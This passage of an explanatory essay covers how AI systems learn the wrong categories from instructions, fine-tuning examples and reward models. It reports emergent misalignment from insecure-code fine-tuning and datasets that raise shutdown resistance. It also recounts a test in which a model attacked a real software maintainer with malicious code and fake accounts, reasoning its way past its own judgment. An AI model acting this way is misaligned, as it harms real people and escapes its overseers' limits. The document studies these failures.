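Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the ordinary policy. With $\omega = 1.5$ and a separately trained model for the part without language, π0.5 touched the right object in 46.3% of trials instead of 30.8%. The separate model did not receive the instruction, so the improvement suggests that π0.5 already responded to the instruction but gave it too little weight.

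The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. For most scenes, the team trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each of two others. Given three identical cups, it went for the correct one in only 20% of trials when told to take the left cup and 30% when told to take the right. With a second demonstration, success at putting a cup on a plate rose from 2 trials in 10 to 8, but success with the right-hand cup fell from 3 to 2.

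These policies output only movements, so nobody can ask them which cup is the left one, and the middle step of the test can't be done. The instructions were clear enough that an open case is unlikely. I would call this a divergence in deciding cues. A person relies on the sentence to determine which task someone has requested, but the objects on the table influence these policies more than the sentence does.

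### Fine-tuning examples as a specification

Developers can also specify behaviour with examples. When they fine-tune a model on a set of responses, they usually want to change its behaviour in one kind of situation, but the examples don't show where the change should stop. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned language models on code with security holes, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to ordinary prompts unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect.

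The most informative control kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the models can't have been responding to the code alone. Giving someone unsafe code without a warning suggests carelessness or malice, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it doesn't.

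Generalizing more broadly than intended doesn't always involve harm. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it were living in the 19th century. The training examples fit "uses old names for birds" and "writes like someone from the 19th century" equally well, and they didn't specify how the model should treat other topics. A person would probably assume that nothing else should change, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include that assumption.

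People are also poor at predicting which broader category a model will learn. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. The program found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 86% for a frontier language model and 50% for guessing.

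The program searched for surprising datasets, so the 63% doesn't show how often ordinary data has hidden effects. A dataset could also qualify by raising a behaviour only modestly above its usual rate. But hidden effects also occur when no one is searching for them. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a business-skills dataset used in training Claude Opus 4.7 made the deployed model more dishonest.

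According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow examples have broad effects, measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and some apparent misalignment may be a general loss of ability. One explanation for the broad effects is that the broad category exists before fine-tuning and the examples only activate it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the most direct evidence. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's representations that several unrelated kinds of bad data share. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without such fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), a model's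 internal activations before fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

**What keeps learning narrow.** Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied a more limited kind of breadth, which is whether behaviour learned under one system prompt carries over to others. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They measured narrowness as

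$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over other prompts},$$

where $B(s)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$. One of the behaviours was mentioning goblins. They chose it because OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona prompt, and its chatbot had then started to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. When Qwen3-4B learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so $\Delta$ was 16.6 points.

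Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. They suggest that if the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default too, and the behaviour spreads to other prompts. They fine-tuned 120 models, using four behaviours, 15 prompts and two base models. Before each run, they measured how far the model's average internal state under the training prompt was from its state with no system prompt. Greater distance correlated with less spread, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

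They got better evidence than the correlation by changing the distance. They first trained a model under a "playful mentor" prompt to respond to web text as it would with no system prompt, which brought the two personas closer together. When they then taught it sycophancy under the mentor prompt, this first step reduced $\Delta$ from 26.0 to 5.6 points. For goblins, it reduced $\Delta$ only from 61.9 to 51.3, so distance isn't the whole explanation.

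They also found a way to keep learning narrow, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\right)\right].$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the one in training and $s_0$ is the default context with no system prompt. The penalty grows as the two models' responses to a query $x$ diverge in that context. In effect, it adds an assumption a person would have made, that the model should otherwise stay the same. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and its rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

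The experiments used small models and varied the system prompt, not the subject of conversation, so they don't directly explain why training on insecure code should affect a model's answers about everyday life. The penalty also works only if the developer knows which context should stay unchanged and can state it as a prompt.

### A model that acted against its own answers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which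 the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so its behaviour could be read as a simple category error in which it treated a real person as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. They started from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. To the summary of earlier work that it would continue from, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

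With little added information, Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer, which fits a category error. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. If the wrong classification had been causing the attack, correcting it should have made attacks less common, so the result suggests that the model acted against its own judgment. When the researchers also added a direct prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

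Even so, the model may not have classified the maintainer correctly while attacking. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the model may have had the right category but not applied it until someone asked.

In the runs with all 16 additions, Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often as the task went on. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was a planted target, although human programmers commonly use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. It differs from mistaking texture for shape, because a network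 that makes that mistake doesn't tend to err in whichever direction helps it finish a task.

Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven, that often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. In the runs where they held back, Opus 5's reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5's mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The category "out of scope" seems to have influenced Opus 5's actions far more than Mythos 5's. Newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment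 test, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded completing tasks so strongly that it favoured convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training process and their evidence is indirect. If they are right, better examples of who counts as a real person would probably not have prevented the attack, because Mythos 5 could already tell who was a real person when asked.

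## Human feedback fitted with the wrong feature

People often find it easier to judge a result than to describe in advance what they want, so developers train reward models on judgments, such as which of two answers is better. Unlike an instruction, a judgment doesn't name a category. The reward model has to infer which features led to the judgment, and it can only use the features it has.

### One judgment, two sets of features

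Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) provide a notation for this problem in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. A person receives observations $o_H$ and reduces them to the features that matter for the task, $\phi_H(o_H)$. A robot receives observations $o_R$ from its own sensors and represents them with its own features, $\phi_R(o_R)$. The person judges with a reward function $r_H(\phi_H(o_H))$, and the robot looks for a function $r_\theta(\phi_R(o_R))$ that explains the same judgments.

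Suppose the robot is carrying coffee across a desk, and the person pushes its arm away from a laptop. If the robot represents only the length of its path and the tilt of the mug, it can't attribute the push to the laptop. The push made the path longer, so the robot's best explanation is that the person likes long paths. It will then take needless detours on an empty desk.

Bobu and colleagues measure the match between the two sets of features as

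$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s}\left\lVert F^\top\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\right\rVert^2 - \lambda\dim(\Phi_R).$$

The first term measures how well a linear map $F$ can reconstruct the person's features from the robot's over all situations $s$, much as a linear probe would. The second penalises the robot for every feature it represents, to discourage irrelevant ones. A high score doesn't guarantee the right reward. The robot may represent both the person's feature and another one that explains the same judgments, and training may fit the reward to the wrong one. Also, nobody can write down $\phi_H$ in full for a judgment like "helpful".

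In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show how a learner can infer the wrong preference by ignoring how a person sees a situation. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

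Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, makes the observer's assumption. It looks for the reward $R$ that best explains a path $\zeta$, given the true layout $T$. Rane and colleagues infer the reward together with $\tilde{T}$, the layout as the person understands it:

$$P(R,\tilde{T}\mid\zeta) \propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde{T})\,P(R,\tilde{T}).$$

Both methods were tested on simulated mazes in which some wall squares were actually passages. One walker preferred a pink goal but didn't know about the passages, so it could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes and went to a yellow goal in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred pink, and it did as well as the standard method when the walker knew about the passages.

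Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people and asked what each walker knew and wanted. The participants' answers were much closer to those of the joint method, so people seem to take another person's concepts into account without being told to.

The paper also gives an upper bound on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring the person's view:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1,$$

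where $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards and $R_{\max}$ is the largest single reward. In these mazes the bound isn't very informative. Mistaking a passage for a wall gives the largest possible mismatch, which is 2. If $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, the bound is then no lower than the largest difference that any two policies could have. The simulation is better evidence that the problem is real.

The joint method's task was easy because there were only two possible views of the maze to choose between. A chatbot developer has no such list of the ways people might see an answer.

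### The Bradley–Terry model and the longer answer

Developers usually fit these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))$.

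Suppose people always choose the better answer and don't care about length, but the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that sees only length can give the longer answer a fixed advantage $d$. Its average loss is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(d)-0.2\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=0.8$. That gives $d=\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4$, or about 1.39. The model predicts 80% of the judgments correctly without having learned anything about quality. A million more comparisons from the same source would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

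A real reward model can detect more than length, but the problem remains. Suppose it can also identify the better answer some of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. In the best-fitting model, the longer answer's advantage is still 1.39. The table shows what happens when the shorter answer looks better.

| How often the model recognises the better answer | Reward gap in favour of the shorter answer | Probability that the shorter answer is preferred |
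|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.29 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 69% |
| 99% | 3.21 | 96% |

In the first row, length outweighs the model's own estimate of quality. A model that ignored length would predict people's choices less accurately, so this is not a failure of training. But a feature can predict a judgment well without being the reason for it. Length probably matters most on difficult questions, where the model has trouble recognising a good answer.

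The 80% is an exaggeration. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research that found the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets. A model whose only input is length would then give the longer answer an advantage of 0.24 to 0.53. According to the same research, reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

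It is also not always clear that length is the wrong feature. An answer may be longer because it contains a step the reader needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one, however many comparisons there are.

### What current reward models favour

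In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models: four recent ones near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model scored a wrong answer higher because of its form.

**Length.** The test used a set of school maths problems, each with three generated solutions: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier correct one (about 480 words). A model that judges by correctness should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually preferred the correct one when it was much longer. Several newer models instead preferred the wrong solution more often when the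 correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Some of the penalty could also come from mistakes introduced in rewriting a solution to nearly three times its length.

To test how reward models treat hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models tended to rank plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

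The test of agreement with the user included only questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred to agree in 24% to 63% of cases. The range for the four recent models was 24% to 58%.

When the models had to choose from a list of options, their accuracy depended on the position of the correct option, with deviations of 2 to 28%.

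**Model style.** To estimate how closely a text matched a language model's style, the researchers also measured how much more likely the text was under that model than under a panel of others. The average correlation with reward was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of particular language models. Squared, these correlations account for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. A reward model may therefore score an answer higher partly because it sounds like a familiar model.

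General-purpose models have a related problem when they assess work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Style could explain this, but models might also overrate their output because they can't detect the mistakes they have just made.

Correctness gives a clear standard, but people also care about other things. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human judges on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, and ideally they differed only in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

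On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. Three general-purpose models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models have since replaced all three.

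The reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data whose imbalances were modest. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. People also favoured jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. This would make sense if jargon tended to appear in answers that were better for other reasons, as length does in the worked example. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between the answers.

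### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

A reward model gets most of its features from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether preferences carry over too. They used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question, so the results don't depend on which answers a researcher thinks to try.

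Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest to variants of "Freedom".

The pattern was similar across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Christian and colleagues used words that psychologists had classified as about agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had five communion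 words and no agency words.

The same difference was present in the language models themselves, before anyone had trained them on preferences. To find which words distinguish two language models most, the researchers treated the difference between them as a kind of reward. If they give a word the probabilities $p$ and $q$, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p).$$

A word that one model gives a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.4 scores 0.35. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ keeps scores low for words that neither model would use, since the logarithms of their probabilities can differ enormously. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction of Llama, and the gap was generally wider for larger models.

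Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed in the first third of training, then stayed about the same. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

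A clear gap also remained in two models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a penalty that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences. So the amount of data isn't the only factor, and nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the training method.

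### A difference of categories or of values?

A person who answers "freedom" and one who answers "love" may agree on what both words mean. Similarly, two reward models could sort words into agency and communion in the same way but rank them differently. There is no evidence in the token search that Llama mistakes freedom for a kind of relationship. The models seem to differ in values, meaning how much weight they give to features that both represent.

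The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. This is evidence against the explanation that "Love" is just more common in Gemma's training text, because a general bias toward certain words would have raised their ranking for both questions.

For the developer, though, the reward model is supposed to represent the human category "answers that people prefer". If the people who gave the feedback agree about a case and the model ranks it differently, that is a category divergence in graded structure. If they disagree, the model has no single human category to match, and its inherited preference determines the ranking. The two reward models did move towards each other during training. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words like "families". The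 comparisons therefore contained some information about the balance people wanted, but not always enough to outweigh the models' initial preferences.

Hedging is easier to classify. Few people would call a confident wrong answer better than a hesitant right one if they knew which was right. A reward model that scores the confident wrong answer higher is using confidence as a sign of correctness, which is a difference in deciding cues. Agreement with the user falls somewhere in between, because some people do want a chatbot to agree with them.

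### Changing the comparisons

The most direct fix is to add comparisons in which the unwanted feature no longer predicts the choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate that feature. They trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the effect varied a lot between features.

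| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, and answers with lists about as often, so pushing them further away from both features increased their disagreement with people. The design of the new pairs probably contributed, because the exaggerated feature always appears in the worse answer, which teaches the model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant.

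Ties are a better way to show that a feature is irrelevant. If two answers are equally good and differ only in length, labelling them a tie pushes the advantage of length towards zero. In the worked example, adding as many ties as there are ordinary comparisons would lower the advantage from 1.39 to 0.62. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives how much each tie would reduce reliance on a spurious feature, then trains on the most useful ones. This achieved similar reductions with fewer ties than random selection needed. Calculating the effect exactly requires knowing which features are spurious, so the paper also tests approximations for when these are unknown.

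*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a method that does not require naming the spurious features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify which qualities should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and to rewrite answers, raising or lowering one quality at a time. They also create ties by placing two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is useful. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with the largest gain in safety. It depends on how the language model judges quality, so if that model rates confident answers as more accurate, the reward model may learn the same mistake from the rewrites.

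Wang and colleagues kept the existing comparisons but weighted them differently. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the reward model's errors on a benchmark, then chose weights intended to make it rely less on style. In the benchmark's hard cases, the correct answer is shorter or plainer than the wrong one. Accuracy on these rose from 42.4%, which is worse than guessing, to 56.6%. In the easy cases, where style favours the correct answer, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. When both answers had the same style, it hardly changed (70.6% before and 69.1% after), which indicates that the reward model relied less on style but had not become better at judging content.

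As a side effect, accuracy fell by 44 points in the easy cases of safety questions that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal and chosen an answer at least twice as long. Their method had given these pairs very little weight and reversed the labels of about a quarter of them. When they restored the pairs' normal weight and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points and the improvement on the hard cases remained. In those pairs, the chosen answer was longer because it answered the question, so treating length as spurious everywhere had removed some of the evidence that refusing can be wrong.

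### Changing what the reward model computes

Fein and colleagues repaired finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's representations of hedged answers and of plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging, $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every representation $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

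After this step, the reward head can't use anything that lies along $\mathbf{p}$. This works well if the direction contains only the unwanted feature.

The repair mostly worked for hedging. The repaired models preferred a plain answer on questions they got right and a hedged one on questions they got wrong. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on answers of many kinds, although the researchers had found the direction for length using only maths problems. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark, fell by less than one point.

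The same repair can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favoured high-confidence statements when the answer was correct. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another that was better calibrated to begin with. A weaker version of the repair avoided this loss.

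The method worked poorly for model style and for agreement with the user. When the researchers removed the direction for agreement, the models agreed less with users who were wrong, but also with users who were right. This makes sense because agreeing with a correct user is part of giving a correct answer. Model style seems to depend on many cues that vary with the question, so removing one direction isn't enough.

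A different approach strengthens the feature that ought to matter. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that one should be able to guess a question from a good answer to it, and that padding or flattery doesn't help with the guess. They train a decoder to reconstruct the representation $x$ of a question from the representation $u$ of an answer. The reconstruction error is

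$$s = \lVert \hat{L}u+\hat{b}-x\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{b}$ are the decoder's weights. Including this error in Bradley–Terry training has roughly the effect of subtracting a multiple of $s$ from the reward, so answers that stray from the question score lower.

The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. With this signal, the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, and its preference between longer and shorter versions of the same answer nearly disappeared.

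However, the decoder was no better than chance at telling which of two answers people had chosen. It measures whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is good, and an on-topic answer can be false. It can also penalise the refusal of a dangerous request as off topic. Even with the signal switched off in extreme cases, accuracy on safety fell by 1.5 points in the larger of the two models and by 4 points in the smaller one.

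Across these studies, hedging, jargon and vagueness were the easiest to correct. Length can also be corrected, but it is easy to overcorrect, both in training data and in a repair. Agreement with the user is the hardest to correct because it is right in some conversations and wrong in others, and only someone who knows the correct answer can tell which.

Confirming that a repair has worked is also difficult. Unwanted features often occur together, so a reward model that stops relying on one may rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can settle the question, even with access to the true reward, because a policy trained on the repaired reward will produce answers that the set doesn't contain.

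## What optimization does with a reward that merges two outcomes

A reward model that fails to distinguish two outcomes does little harm until a policy trains on its scores. Training makes high-scoring outcomes more common, whether or not people would count them as successes. A short formula relates the size of this increase to the scores, what the policy already does, and how strong the optimization is.

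### How training reweights outcomes

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the starting one. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $r(\tau)$ is the reward for a whole attempt $\tau$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

The second term grows as the two policies diverge, and the temperature $\beta$ sets how much that costs. The best policy under this objective is

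$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the objective can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. The reward model gives these outcomes rewards of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, and the temperature is 0.5.

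| Outcome | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.14 | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.42 | 21% |
| Other failure | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 51% |

Training makes both success and the wrong drawer more common, at the expense of the other failures. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.32 here. The wrong drawer meets this condition, even though its average reward is lower than that of success.

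### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visual reward models, which score a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The simulator recorded every drawer's position, so the researchers could measure outcomes without the reward model.

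The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. The team fine-tuned it on scores from Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. In other runs they used scores from RoboReward-8B, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in *RoboReward* (2026). As a control, they used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tested some of the policies on a real robot arm without further training. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

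| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images (explained below) | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

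Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, and both rose in all five runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought training on Robometer was working.

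On the real robot, wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after training on Robometer than after training on true completion. With 120 trials per condition, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points. The rise in success on the real robot is less certain and could be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues also trained from a different starting policy and compared the same simulated trials before and after training. Over five runs, 302 trials changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures, while only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures. As in the worked example, the added successes and wrong-object failures mainly replaced other failures.

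### What the reward model counts as success

A high score for the wrong drawer could mean that the images were hard to read. To test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, the team rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions.

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
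| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer should have reversed its ranking, but it gave the attempts that opened the middle drawer an even higher score. It did distinguish between kinds of task, since its scores fell almost to zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup. Its learned category therefore seems closer to "opened a drawer" than to "opened the drawer in the instruction". RoboReward-8B made the same mistake when the instruction named the top drawer, giving attempts that opened the middle drawer 4.91 out of 5 and attempts that opened the top one 4.83.

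This also explains why a simple repair failed. The team subtracted the score under the top-drawer instruction from the score under the original instruction, which should have canceled out whatever the two scores shared. But the resulting score usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

### Why accuracy hides the flaw

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was 0.539 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

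Luo and colleagues point out that the overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROC against wrong-object failures and the AUROC against other failures. If $w$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{overall}} = w \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-w) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}.$$

The starting policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so $w = 72/424 \approx 0.17$. Robometer's AUROC against other failures was 0.914, so its AUROC against all failures is $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$.

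Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and only 0.93 if it had scored every success above every wrong-object failure. Most of the score comes from the easy task of telling a successful robot from one that has achieved very little. Average accuracy hid the errors on waterbirds on land for the same reason.

The mix of failures also changes during training. After the policy was trained on Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures made up about a third of all failures. If Robometer's accuracy on each kind of failure stayed the same, its overall AUROC would fall to about 0.79. Training moves the policy towards the cases that the reward model judges least accurately, so an accuracy score from before training overstates its accuracy afterwards.

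### A check before training

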